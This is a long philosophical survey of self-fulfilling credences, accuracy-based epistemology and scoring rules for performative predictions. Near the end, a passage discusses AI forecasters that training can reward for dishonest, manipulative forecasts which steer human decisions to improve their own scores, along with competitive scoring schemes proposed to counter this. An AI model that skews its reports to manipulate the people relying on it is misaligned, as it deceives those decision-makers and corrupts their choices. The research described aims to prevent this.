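Another option is to accept the bribes, as Richard Pettigrew does in "Making Things Right", a chapter of the 2018 collection *Epistemic Consequentialism*. He grants that the resulting verdicts are counterintuitive, but offers an explanation of why the intuitions don't show that consequentialism is false. An explanation of this sort might start from the fact that cases like the mind-reading children in the summerhouse are rare, so following the evidence is nearly always the way to be accurate. People could easily come to regard it as a requirement in its own right and then apply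 it where it doesn't serve accuracy. But an opponent could reply that perhaps people think belief aims at accuracy only because following the evidence usually leads to accuracy.

The *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism* says that the technical work in that collection has sometimes obscured the philosophical issue between consequentialists and their opponents. That seems fair of the counting argument about Imps, because whether Emily would be more accurate if she took the bribe is a different question from whether being more accurate would justify her in taking it. More recently, Daniel Singer's book *Right Belief and True Belief* (2023), which Pettigrew reviewed in 2024, defends the view that we should believe whatever leads us to have the most accurate beliefs.

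### Judging states and judging acts

Konek and Levinstein agree that if Emily cares only about accuracy, taking the bribe is her best option, but they deny that this makes the resulting beliefs rational. Their argument starts from the idea that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. Our beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit our desires.

Konek and Levinstein take their interpretation of this idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In her example, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes butter when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. Konek and Levinstein conclude that an act is good insofar as it makes the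 world satisfy someone's desires, and a belief is good insofar as it represents the world accurately. Even if God created light by believing that there was light, the belief would be good because it was true, not because it made itself true.

They then turn this into two measures of value. Let c(w) be a person's credence that w is the actual world, and let c(w ‖ A) be how likely she thinks w would be if she did A. Then

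value of act A at w = [c(w ‖ A) / c(w)] × (how desirable w is)
value of credences q at w = −(inaccuracy of q at w)

The ratio in the first line measures how much doing A would raise the probability of world w. If the probability would rise from 0.3 to 0.4, the ratio is 4/3. The second line has no such ratio, because the effects of a state of mind don't count toward its evaluation.

The same rule for forming preferences applies to both. A person should prefer whatever she estimates to have the greater value, and she should normally make the estimate with her present, unconditional credences. For an act, this means multiplying its value at each world by c(w) and adding up the results. The c(w) cancels the one in the ratio, which leaves

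the sum, over all worlds w, of c(w ‖ A) × (how desirable w is)

This is the causal formula. For a state of mind there is nothing to cancel, so the weights are still c(w), and the result is the act-insensitive formula. Konek and Levinstein can therefore explain why the two formulas differ without saying that people should judge acts and beliefs with different sets of credences. The cancellation itself gives little independent support, since someone who thinks beliefs should get credit for their effects could put the same ratio in the second line. The argument depends mostly on the claim about direction of fit.

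Suppose that Emily has taken the bribe. She is certain that there is no child in front of her and that all the others will come out. Since she still has her evidence, she also knows that the chance of a child in front of her is 1. Under Konek and Levinstein's principle of Deference to Chance, she should use that chance when she estimates accuracy. She should therefore think that a credence of 1 in all eleven propositions would be more accurate than her own credences, because it would fit the world as it now is perfectly. Those credences wouldn't have stayed accurate if she had adopted them, because the summerhouse children would have responded to her credence about the child on the grass. But she is judging how well the credences fit the world, not what would happen if she adopted them.

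On their account, a person is epistemically irrational if she prefers some other state to her own, or should prefer it given her evidence. This condemns every credence Emily could have about the child on the grass except 1. In Leap it condemns nothing, and in Promotion it condemns everything but 0.5:

| Case | Best acts for accuracy | Rational states |
|---|---|---|
| Imps | credence 0 in the child on the grass | credence 1 |
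| Leap | credence 0 or 1 in success | any credence |
| Promotion | credence 0.5 in promotion | credence 0.5 |

Greaves says one feels pulled in two directions about Leap, towards requiring an extreme credence and towards permitting any. Konek and Levinstein attribute the first pull to judging Bob's acts and the second to judging his states. They find a similar tension in Promotion, where Greaves saw none. Alice's best act is always to adopt a credence of 0.5, but the state she should prefer depends on the credence she already has. When no credence matches the chance it produces, every state fails their test, and they accept that a person in that situation is irrational whatever she believes.

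### Why states should matter more

The remaining question is why epistemologists should favor the judgment about states. Konek and Levinstein answer that if we judge adopting a credence by the accuracy it produces, we have no reason not to judge building a particle collider, reading your sister's diary, or choosing a breakfast cereal the same way. Skipping breakfast might leave you with less accurate beliefs by lunchtime, but nobody would call it epistemically irrational. They conclude that judging an act by the accuracy it produces is a practical judgment, even if the person cares only about accuracy.

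They add that "the act of adopting a credence" may describe more than one act. Suppose Emily has two mental switches, either of which would make her certain that the grass is empty. If she uses one, all the summerhouse children will come out, but if she uses the other, each will have only an even chance of coming out. Both switches give her the same credence about the child in front of her, so the act-sensitive formula can't be evaluating the credence alone.

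Carr's dilemma is that we must give up either conditionalization or the idea that rational belief pursues accuracy. If Emily's rational credences are less accurate than others she could have had, how can epistemic norms be a good means to accuracy? Konek and Levinstein reply with an analogy. Suppose you want to give your partner a present she wants. You could buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. This would match the present to her desires more reliably than paying attention to what she likes, but it would be the wrong way to get a match. Similarly, epistemic norms are a good means to the kind of accuracy that comes from fitting one's credences to the world.

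The analogy is persuasive about Emily, but accepting it means conceding a good deal to Carr, since accuracy is no longer the whole aim. A believer also has to achieve it in the right way, and someone could argue that this just means following the evidence. Konek and Levinstein would answer that the requirement follows from what makes a belief good, and that no separate rule about evidence is needed.

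### Carr's objection about Handstand

Carr discusses an analogy with Newcomb's problem that James Joyce had used to defend a similar separation. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that you would also take an open box containing a thousand. Causal decision theorists say that you should take both, since your choice can't change what is in the closed box. But suppose that before the prediction somebody offers you a pill that will make you take only the closed box. Causal decision theorists say that you should swallow it, because the predictor will then put the million in the box, but that you still act irrationally when you later leave the thousand behind. Similarly, it could be a good idea to adopt certain credences even though it is irrational to have them.

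Carr replies that Joyce's analogy requires two things to judge, one to recommend and one to condemn. Newcomb's problem has two, since swallowing the pill and leaving the money are separate acts. Imps also seems to have two, because Emily's update leaves her with a belief that her evidence refutes. But suppose that in Handstand you go from a credence of 0.5 to certainty that you will succeed. Your new state is not itself defective, since it is probabilistic, matches the chance, and will turn out to be perfectly accurate. A critic can object only that you reached it by a bad update. If the critic also recommends that update because it leads to accuracy, they are recommending and condemning the same thing.

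Konek and Levinstein can avoid the contradiction because they regard certainty as a rational state in cases like this. But then they can't say what was wrong with becoming certain, which violates only conditionalization. If you care only about accuracy, it was among the best things you could do, and your new state passes their test.

They could point out that when your credence was 0.5, you would have preferred to keep it there. But now that you are certain, you prefer to stay certain. To say that you should have stayed at 0.5, we would need a reason why your earlier preference should override the later one.

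## Self-defeating credences and probabilistic coherence

Someone who cares only about accuracy may have to violate conditionalization in Handstand, but her credences at any one time can still be coherent, meaning that they form a probability function. In "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013), Michael Caie argued that in some self-defeating cases the most accurate credences a person could have are incoherent, and he concluded that it is sometimes rational to be incoherent.

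Carr sets out the argument using Frustrating Handstand, where your yoga teacher tells you that you will do a handstand (H) if and only if your credence in H is at most 0.5. Since there is no fixed point, you will want to revise any coherent credence as soon as you notice it. If you notice that your credence in H is at most 0.5, you can infer H and should be certain of it. But then your credence is above 0.5, which makes H false, so your credence should be 0, which makes H true again.

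In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) turns Greaves's Promotion case into one of the same kind, where Alice will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will is below 0.5.

### Caie's two arguments

One of Caie's arguments is that probabilistic coherence can conflict with self-knowledge. Suppose H is the proposition that your credence in H is at most 0.5, and suppose a rational person is always certain whether her credence in H is above 0.5. If your credence in H is at most 0.5, you are certain that it is, so you are certain of H, and your credence in H is 1, which is a contradiction. If your credence in H is above 0.5, you are certain of not-H, and coherence then requires a credence of 0 in H, which is also a contradiction. So you can't be coherent and also have this self-knowledge. If you gave up coherence, you could keep the self-knowledge by having a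 credence of 0.6 in H and being certain of not-H.

The other argument is about accuracy:

1. A rational person aims at accuracy, so she should judge credences by how accurate she would be if she had them.
2. In the handstand case, the credences with the lowest total Brier penalty are 0.5 in H and 0 in not-H.
3. These credences are incoherent, because coherent credences in H and not-H add up to 1.
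4. So a rational person in this case should be incoherent.

To check the second step, let x be your credence in H and y your credence in not-H. If x is at most 0.5, H is true and the total penalty is (1 − x)² + y². This is lowest at x = 0.5 and y = 0, where it is 0.25. If x is above 0.5, H is false and the penalty is x² + (1 − y)², which is more than 0.25 whatever y is. For coherent credences, y = 1 − x, so the penalty is 2(1 − x)² when x is at most 0.5 and 2x² when x is above 0.5. Its minimum is 0.5, at x = 0.5.

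Only your credence in H affects whether you do the handstand, so without coherence your credence in not-H could match the truth perfectly. Coherence ties your credence in not-H to your credence in H, which doubles the penalty.

### Two senses of dominance

Caie's conclusion seems to contradict a theorem that James Joyce proved in 1998. Joyce showed that for every incoherent credence function, some coherent one is more accurate in every possible world. The Brier penalty is one of the measures for which this holds. For credences of 0.5 in H and 0 in not-H, one such rival is 0.75 and 0.25:

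| Credences in H and not-H | Penalty if H is true | Penalty if H is false | Penalty if you adopt them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rival has a lower penalty whether H is true or false. But if you adopted it, your credence in H would be above 0.5, so H would be false and your penalty would be 1.125. Every other coherent rival that beats Caie's credences in both columns has a credence in H between about 0.65 and 0.79, so adopting it would also make H false and remove its advantage.

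Joyce and Caie are therefore using different senses of dominance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one action strongly dominates another in decision theory if it has greater utility in every possible state of the world. Joyce's version compares credence functions in every world, including worlds where you don't have them. Carr calls this N-dominance, for "nonconsequentialist". In C-dominance, the consequentialist version, the states are dependency hypotheses, and each credence function gets the score it would have if you adopted it. In the handstand case, you know exactly what each credence would cause, so there is only one dependency hypothesis, and C-dominance depends only on the last column. Caie's credences C-dominate all others, although the pair 0.75 and 0.25 N-dominates them.

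Joyce argued that we should avoid N-dominated credences because it is irrational to have credences that necessarily score badly. Carr objects that this is at least as good a reason to avoid C-dominated credences, which would leave you less accurate than some alternative whatever the rest of the world is like. If both kinds of dominance disqualify a credence function, then every credence function in this case is disqualified.

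In 2013 Joyce replied to Caie by distinguishing acts from states, using the analogy with Newcomb's problem. Adopting credences of 0.5 and 0 may be a good act, like swallowing the pill, but it leaves you in a bad state. This reply is easier to accept here than in Handstand, because incoherent credences look defective even to someone who doesn't know how you acquired them.

### Campbell-Moore's reply

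According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Campbell-Moore argued in a 2015 reply to Caie that coherence does not cause the failure of self-knowledge. Campbell-Moore also argued that Caie's accuracy criterion itself causes such failures, depends on the scoring rule and conflicts with betting arguments. The 2016 thesis develops these objections.

Suppose again that H is true if and only if your credence in H is at most 0.5. Caie's criterion requires you to have a credence of exactly 0.5 in H. You will then be only half sure that your credence is at most 0.5, although it is. So giving up coherence for accuracy doesn't guarantee self-knowledge. This failure depends on H being true when your credence is exactly 0.5. In the version Caie discusses, the proposition is true only if your credence in it is below 0.5. The best credences are then 0.5 in the proposition and 1 in its negation, and you are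 correctly certain that your credence isn't below 0.5. But Campbell-Moore needs only one case to show that the criterion and self-knowledge can conflict.

The criterion also recommends different credences in logically equivalent sentences. "H or 2 + 2 = 5" is true exactly when H is, but your credence in it has no effect on the handstand, so the criterion recommends being certain of it and only half sure of H. In another of Campbell-Moore's examples, a proposition is true exactly when your credence in it is strictly between −0.25 and 0.5. If negative credences are possible, the best one is −0.25, with a penalty of about 0.06. The best credence between 0 and 1 is 0.5, with a penalty of 0.25. We could rule out negative credences by definition, but then we could no longer say that accuracy explains why credences lie between 0 and 1.

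To show that the scoring rule matters, Campbell-Moore uses a proposition that is true if your credence in it is at most 0.5, and also if that credence is at most 0.6 and your credence in its negation is at least 0.2. There are two serious candidates:

| Credences in the proposition and its negation | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
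| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.6 |

The logarithmic penalty is −ln x for credence x in a truth and −ln(1 − x) for credence x in a falsehood. Like the Brier penalty, it is strictly proper, but minimizing the two penalties leads to different credences here. Joyce's argument for coherence doesn't depend on which measure we choose within a wide range, because they lead to the same requirement. Caie could say that one measure is correct, or that each person may use her own, but either answer needs a further argument.

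The column for plain distance matters because of betting. Joyce (2009) notes that some philosophers defend coherence by arguing that incoherent people are disposed to make self-defeating choices, such as accepting bets that together guarantee a loss. In the original threshold case, even coherent people face a sure loss if they bet at their credences. With a credence of 0.4 in H, you would sell for 40p a bet that pays £1 if H is true, and H will be true. With a credence of 0.6, you would buy the bet for 60p, and H will be false.

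Campbell-Moore considers the advice to minimize the average guaranteed loss and shows that this amounts to minimizing plain distance. In the table, this yields recommendations of 0.5 and 0, while the Brier penalty yields 0.6 and 0.2. Campbell-Moore rejects both recommendations and suggests that people shouldn't bet at their credences in such cases.

Caie also cannot replace coherence with a slightly weaker requirement. Campbell-Moore proves that, given a rich enough language, the criterion can require any credences close enough to the truth. Suppose a mind reader wants you to have credences of 0.9 in H and 0.2 in not-H. She makes H true if you do, false if you have any other credences at least as close to 1 and 0, and true in all remaining cases. Your penalty is then 0.05 if you comply and higher if you don't.

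Caie could reply that strange credences are appropriate in strange circumstances, just as a large enough prize can make almost any action sensible. That is a fair answer to the mind-reader case, but it makes incoherence look more like a way to get a reward than a response to evidence.

Campbell-Moore instead follows Konek and Levinstein in judging states by how well they fit the world as it is. Suppose your credence in H is 1/3. Then H is true, and the state that fits the world best has a credence of 1 in H and 0 in not-H. Once you adopt it, H is false, and the opposite state fits best. Incoherent states are never best by this standard, but you can't settle on a credence by following it.

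### Giving up full self-knowledge

You have to keep revising your credence in H only if you can tell whether it is at most 0.5. If you think it equally likely that it is or isn't, you can coherently have a credence of 0.5 in H.

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, and improves them over time. One theorem shows that the algorithm can be approximately right about its own probabilities. If the probability of a sentence is inside a given interval by more than a small margin, the algorithm assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that it is inside. If the probability is outside by more than the margin, the algorithm assigns that claim a probability near 0. The theorem guarantees nothing when the probability is within the margin of an endpoint, but the margin shrinks towards zero over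 time.

In a series of sentences, one for each day, each sentence says that its own probability that day is at most 0.5. If the probability were well below 0.5, the algorithm would be nearly certain of this, and therefore of the sentence, which contradicts the low probability. If it were well above 0.5, the algorithm would be nearly certain that the sentence was false, which contradicts the high probability. So the probabilities must converge to 0.5.

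This is a good answer to Caie's argument from self-knowledge, since it keeps nearly everything that made self-knowledge attractive, but it doesn't answer the argument from accuracy. Credences of 0.5 in H and 0.5 in not-H still have twice the penalty of Caie's, whether or not you know you have them. The answer also doesn't help a person who learns exactly what her credence is, perhaps because the yoga teacher tells her.

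### Indeterminate credences

Another response is to deny that your credence in H must be precise. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, on which the liar sentence "this sentence is not true" is neither true nor false. In the adapted theory, the sentence saying that its own probability is at most 0.5 is also neither true nor false, and its probability is the range from 0 to 1, not a single number. The principle of self-knowledge then needs a small change, so that if it is *true* that your credence is at most 0.5, you are certain that it is. In the threshold case this is neither true nor false, so the principle doesn't require you to be certain of anything.

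A related approach represents a person's state of mind by a set of credence functions. According to its abstract, Campbell-Moore's chapter *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* uses such an account to find states that don't undermine themselves. As the thesis explains, a set is stable if collecting the credences that would look best to someone with each function in the set gives back the same set.

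In the threshold case, suppose a set has two members, one certain of H and one certain of not-H. If you were certain of H, H would be false, so certainty of not-H would look best. If you were certain of not-H, H would be true, so certainty of H would look best. Replacing each member with the one that looks best from its position swaps the two, so the set stays the same. A person with a precise credence would alternate between the two endlessly.

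This is harder to apply to an actual handstand, because you will either do one or not. The teacher has told you what happens if your credence is at most 0.5 and if it is higher, but not if it is indeterminate. Suppose she adds that you will do the handstand unless your credence is determinately above 0.5. If your credence were indeterminate, you would then do it, and once you realized this you should be certain of success. But that certainty would make you fail. Theories on which the liar sentence is neither true nor false face a similar problem with the sentence "this sentence is either false or neither".

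The accuracy of an indeterminate state is also hard to measure. Campbell-Moore notes that no measure that gives each set of credence functions a single number is strictly proper, and suggests using a set of penalties instead, one for each function. It is not yet clear what minimizing a set of penalties would mean.

### Why Carr prefers self-fulfilling cases

Carr thinks the threshold case doesn't favour either defenders of coherence or defenders of accuracy, because all the options are unattractive. You can have incoherent credences, which many people find irrational, or coherent ones that you will have to give up when you notice them.

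In Handstand, you can reasonably be unsure and stay unsure. If pursuing accuracy rules this out, that counts against pursuing accuracy more clearly than anything in the threshold case does.

This is a good reason to use Handstand to test the first step of Caie's argument, since the rest of the argument depends on it. But Handstand can't test coherence, because the most accurate credences in that case are coherent. Someone who agrees with Carr that rationality doesn't require us to pursue accuracy can reject Caie's conclusion, but still has to explain what to believe in the threshold case.

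## Scoring a stated forecast that changes the outcome

In most of the cases so far, the outcome depends on what a person privately believes. But depositors, voters and investors can respond only to what a forecaster says, which may differ from what the forecaster believes.

Let f(x) now be the chance of an event if a forecaster *states* a probability of x. If she knows f, her credence after stating x should be f(x), so she should still believe her forecast only if x is a fixed point of f, meaning f(x) = x. Rational belief doesn't require her to state such a forecast, so whether she does depends on what she gains by it.

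### Public predictions

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), made its title phrase famous with the story of an imaginary bank, the Last National Bank, which is sound in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit.

For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy is "in the beginning, a false definition of the situation", which changes people's behaviour and so becomes true. A self-fulfilling credence doesn't have to start out false. The initial falsehood mattered to Merton because the prophet will later cite events as proof of having been right from the start. White trade unionists, for example, kept black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. Exclusion left many black workers with little choice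 but to take strikebreaking jobs, which seemed to confirm the unionists' opinion. In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that prevents what it predicts.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because the public's reaction can falsify them. In 1954, Herbert Simon replied with a fixed point theorem, as did Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but a forecast of victory makes some supporters stay at home. The candidate loses one point for every four points by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent would then produce a vote of 57.5 per cent, but a forecaster who allowed for the reaction in advance could forecast 58 per cent and be right.

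These proofs need the outcome to vary continuously with the forecast, which even standard economic models don't guarantee. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

The 1954 proofs also don't show how to find the right forecast without knowing how people will react. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can learn efficiently from observed outcomes to make calibrated forecasts, even if the response function jumps. The weakest form of calibration requires only that forecasts match outcomes on average. In Frustrating Handstand, where you succeed if and only if the forecast is at most 0.5, a forecaster could state 0.5 or 0.51 at random. The average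 forecast would be 0.505, and you would succeed half the time. Each forecast would still be about as misleading as an even-odds forecast can be, because stating it makes the outcome certain.

Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass much stricter tests of calibration yet have the worst possible expected accuracy. In Leap, for example, where the chance always equals the forecast, a forecaster who always states 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, the highest possible.

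### Why an honest forecast can score worse

A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report their actual credence in an event such as rain tomorrow, but it may not do so if the forecast affects the outcome.

Suppose the depositors of a bank pay some attention to a forecaster, and the chance of a run on the bank is

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.2x

The only fixed point is 0.25. If the forecaster states x, the expected Brier penalty is

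(0.2 + 0.2x)(1 − x)² + (0.8 − 0.2x)x²
= 0.2 − 0.2x + 0.6x²

The slope of this expression is −0.2 + 1.2x, which is zero at x = 1/6. So the forecaster does best by stating about 0.167, although the chance of a run will then be about 0.233. The table splits the penalty into the two parts from the act-sensitive formula: the squared gap between forecast and chance, and the unpredictability of the outcome.

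| Stated forecast | Chance of a run | Squared gap | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 1/6 | 0.2333 | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A small step away from the fixed point costs almost nothing, because the gap is small and the rule squares it. But the same step makes the outcome more predictable, and this gain is proportional to the size of the step. For any smooth response function with slope f′(x), the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

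x − f(x) = f′(x) × (x − 0.5)

At a fixed point the left side is zero, but the right side is zero only if the forecast has no influence there or the fixed point is 0.5. The jumper whom confidence helps only modestly did best at her fixed point because that point was 0.5.

The direction of the forecaster's bias depends on f. With f(x) = 0.2 + 0.2x, she plays down an unlikely bank run. If the chance were 0.6 + 0.2x, the fixed point would be 0.75, but she would score best by stating 0.83, which would make a run more likely than an honest forecast would. If the forecast were self-defeating, with f(x) = 0.3 − 0.2x, she would exaggerate a small danger to reduce it, stating 0.29 instead of the fixed point of 0.25.

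The error can be much more serious when there are several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's forecast affects the chance of a bank run as follows:

f(x) = x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9)

The newspaper could honestly state a 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 chance of a bank run. The expected Brier penalties for these forecasts are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But if it states that a run is certain, the chance of one is about 0.95 and the expected penalty is only 0.054, lower than for any other forecast. A newspaper that cared only about its score would therefore state that a run is certain and probably cause one, although it could have honestly forecast a 10 per cent chance.

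### How inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be

Oesterheld and colleagues consider an expert who knows the response function and reports outcome probabilities to someone who doesn't know the function. They call the forecast with the best expected score "performatively optimal". The term comes from performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that studies predictions that affect what they predict. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point.

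They prove that no strictly proper rule always rewards honesty. In a case like Leap, every forecast produces a matching chance. For any forecast that gives each outcome some probability, a strictly proper rule gives some other forecast a better expected score, because the rule rewards predictability. If the influence of forecasts weakens very slightly, so that the chances move a little towards the first forecast, that forecast becomes the only fixed point. The expected scores hardly change, so the other forecast still does better, although it is no longer honest. They also show that, under mild conditions, if a smooth response function is drawn at random, the probability is zero that a best-scoring forecast which rules nothing out is a fixed point.

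The error is limited, however, if forecasts have limited influence. Suppose that changing a forecast by some amount never changes the chance by more than L times that amount. For two outcomes and the Brier penalty, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the chance it produces is then at most

L × |x − 0.5|

This can't exceed L/2. If L is less than 1, the forecast is also within L/(1 − L) × |x − 0.5| of the fixed point. The first bank example, with L = 0.2 and x = 1/6, reaches both limits, which are about 0.067 and 0.083.

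For other scoring rules, the limit on the gap depends on L, how strongly the rule rewards predictability, and how sharply it penalizes misstatements.

To estimate how large the errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions for forecasts about five outcomes, and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. The distance between the forecast and the resulting chances, treating each as a point in space, averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. Random linear functions may not resemble how people respond to forecasts, so these figures show only that sizeable errors can occur without a specially designed example.

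### Better scoring rules for two outcomes

With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. Let h(x) be the expected penalty for stating x when the chance is x, which is x(1 − x) for the Brier penalty. Every smooth proper rule is determined by its h, and the expected penalty for stating x when the chance is f(x) is

h(x) + h′(x)(f(x) − x)

Setting the slope to zero gives

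x − f(x) = f′(x) × h′(x)/h″(x)

To make the error small, we need a rule for which h′/h″ is small everywhere. The function h(x) = −e^(Kx) has this property when K is large, because the ratio is 1/K for every x. With K = 20, the forecaster in the first bank example does best to state 0.2625, which produces a chance of 0.2525. The error falls from 0.067 to 0.01.

The drawback is that the penalty for a small misstatement becomes very uneven. It is proportional to e^(Kx), so it is e^(K/6) times as large at 2/3 as at 1/2. To keep the error below 0.01 when L can be as large as 1, K has to be 100, which makes the penalty for a mistake near 2/3 about 17 million times as large as for the same mistake near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues note that nobody would realistically pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy at one forecast and a few cents at another. They prove that every rule with such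 a guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

With three or more outcomes, no rule, not even an uneven one, can make the worst-case error shrink faster than in proportion to L as the forecaster's influence becomes small. Roughly, this is because an exponential rule penalizes misstatements severely only in the direction in which the score for honest forecasts changes fastest. A forecast over two outcomes can move only along that line, but a forecast over three can also move sideways, where the penalty is much weaker and a misstatement may still push the chances in a direction the forecaster likes.

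### Removing the reward for predictability

Another approach is to look for a forecast that scores best against the chances it produces, with those chances held fixed. Under a strictly proper rule, such a forecast must be a fixed point. Some learning procedures find one by repeatedly revising the forecast to match the chance that the last forecast produced. In the newspaper example, a forecast that starts below 0.6 will move towards 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 will move towards 0.9. The fixed point reached therefore depends on the starting forecast, not on which fixed point is more predictable or better for the bank.

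This is the act-insensitive formula combined with Deference to Chance, applied to forecasts. Paying the forecaster for her actual score corresponds to the act-sensitive formulas. Konek and Levinstein had to argue that adopting a credence involves both an act and a state that we can judge separately. For stated forecasts the separation is obvious, because the forecaster who states 1/6 has a private credence of 0.233, and nothing is wrong with that credence.

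Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, remove the reward for predictability from the score itself, leaving only the squared gap between the forecast and the chance. Nobody observes the chance directly, but one can estimate the gap if the same forecast x applies on n similar occasions and the event happens on a proportion r of them:

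(r − x)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for luck. If a forecaster states 0.25 for each of ten similar banks and three have runs, the result is 0.0025 − 0.0233, or about −0.021. The true squared gap can't be negative, but the estimates are right on average, so a forecaster who minimizes the expected result will state a fixed point if there is one. The method needs at least two occasions, so it can't score a forecast about a single event, such as one presidential election.

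Carr considered the same score for credences and objected that it could require a credence, 0.79, which the evidence didn't seem to support. The objection is much weaker for public forecasts. A depositor reading the newspaper wants to know how likely a run is now that the forecast is out, and doesn't much care what the evidence supported beforehand.

### Forecasts for someone who has to decide

Forecasts often affect outcomes by changing someone's decision. Boeken (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, gives an example in which an event has a chance of 0.8 if nobody intervenes and 0.25 if somebody does. The event could be a large wave of Covid-19 infections and the intervention a lockdown. If the government intervenes whenever the forecast is above 0.5, no single forecast can be correct. But the forecaster can state both conditional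 probabilities, and these will be correct whatever the government does, as long as the forecast affects infections only through the lockdown decision.

Conditional forecasts can also reward dishonesty, as Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010. Suppose a manager wants a project to succeed and will choose whichever of two plans has the higher stated chance of success. The true chances are 0.5 and 0.25. If the forecaster is honest, the manager chooses the first plan, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she says the first plan has a 0.2 chance, the manager chooses the second, and her expected penalty falls to 0.1875. Her lie goes undetected because the first plan is never tried.

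Othman and Sandholm proved that if a manager always chooses the plan with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster will reveal the best plan. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several ways around this result. One is for the manager to choose at random, giving every plan some chance, but few managers would risk a disastrous plan to get honest forecasts. Another is to give the forecaster a share of the benefits, but the manager would then have to specify how valuable every outcome is.

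### Scoring forecasters against each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) proposes using two or more forecasters and paying each according to how much better she scores than the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the manager towards a predictable plan, because doing so improves everyone's score equally.

Suppose two forecasters advise a manager who believes the more favourable forecast for each plan. If both say that the first plan has a 0.2 chance of success, the manager chooses the second plan and they tie. But either could do better by honestly saying 0.5. The manager would then choose the first plan, and the honest forecaster would have an expected penalty of 0.25, against 0.34 for the other. So lying together isn't an equilibrium, because either forecaster could gain by changing her forecast alone.

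Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this arrangement, the manager chooses the best plan and all the forecasters are honest about it. They have no incentive to lie about the other plans, but no strict incentive to be honest about them either. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, all plans alike and all forecasters alike, only those that score forecasters against each other in this way can produce this result.

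The theorem is about conditional forecasts, but the same cancellation works in the first bank example. Suppose two forecasters state x₁ and x₂, and depositors respond to the average, so that the chance of a run is f = 0.2 + 0.1(x₁ + x₂). The unpredictability of the outcome is the same for both, so it disappears when we subtract the second forecaster's expected penalty from the first's:

(x₁ − f)² − (x₂ − f)²
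= 0.8(x₁² − x₂²) − 0.4(x₁ − x₂)

The first forecaster wants to minimize this. Whatever the second one says, the best choice is x₁ = 0.25, the fixed point. By the same reasoning, the second forecaster should also state 0.25.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true chances. This is a strong assumption about human experts, who usually disagree because they know different things. Hudson regards loosening it as the main remaining theoretical task. The scheme also assumes that forecasters influence events only by forecasting. A forecaster who could secretly sabotage a plan would gain by predicting its failure when her rival didn't expect it.

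Hudson and Oesterheld's group are mainly interested in AI systems that make forecasts but don't act on their own. Such systems might be safer than ones that pursue goals in the world, but not if their training rewards them for making people more predictable. The mathematics is the same for human forecasters, but the assumption of shared knowledge is easier to satisfy with a machine because two forecasts can come from the same model.

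Hudson tested the idea on small simulated problems with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way, which included their influence on the decision in what they optimized, became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Models trained against a copy of themselves became more accurate about all the actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving for longer. This competitive training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

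A forecaster can also mislead someone by leaving out a distinction that matters. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its old software. With separate probabilities for minor and major failures, the old software has an expected value of 7.6 and the new software 7.45. If the forecast combines all failures and the company treats the two kinds as equally likely, the values become 7.1 and 7.83, and the company wrongly replaces the old software. Hudson and colleagues prove that no score for a single forecaster can reliably elicit the simplest adequate list of outcomes. They solve this by letting a second forecaster split the first one's categories further. If the split changes the decision, the second forecaster gains and the first loses, so the first has a reason to leave out only details that wouldn't change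 the decision.

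## Which proposition to condition on

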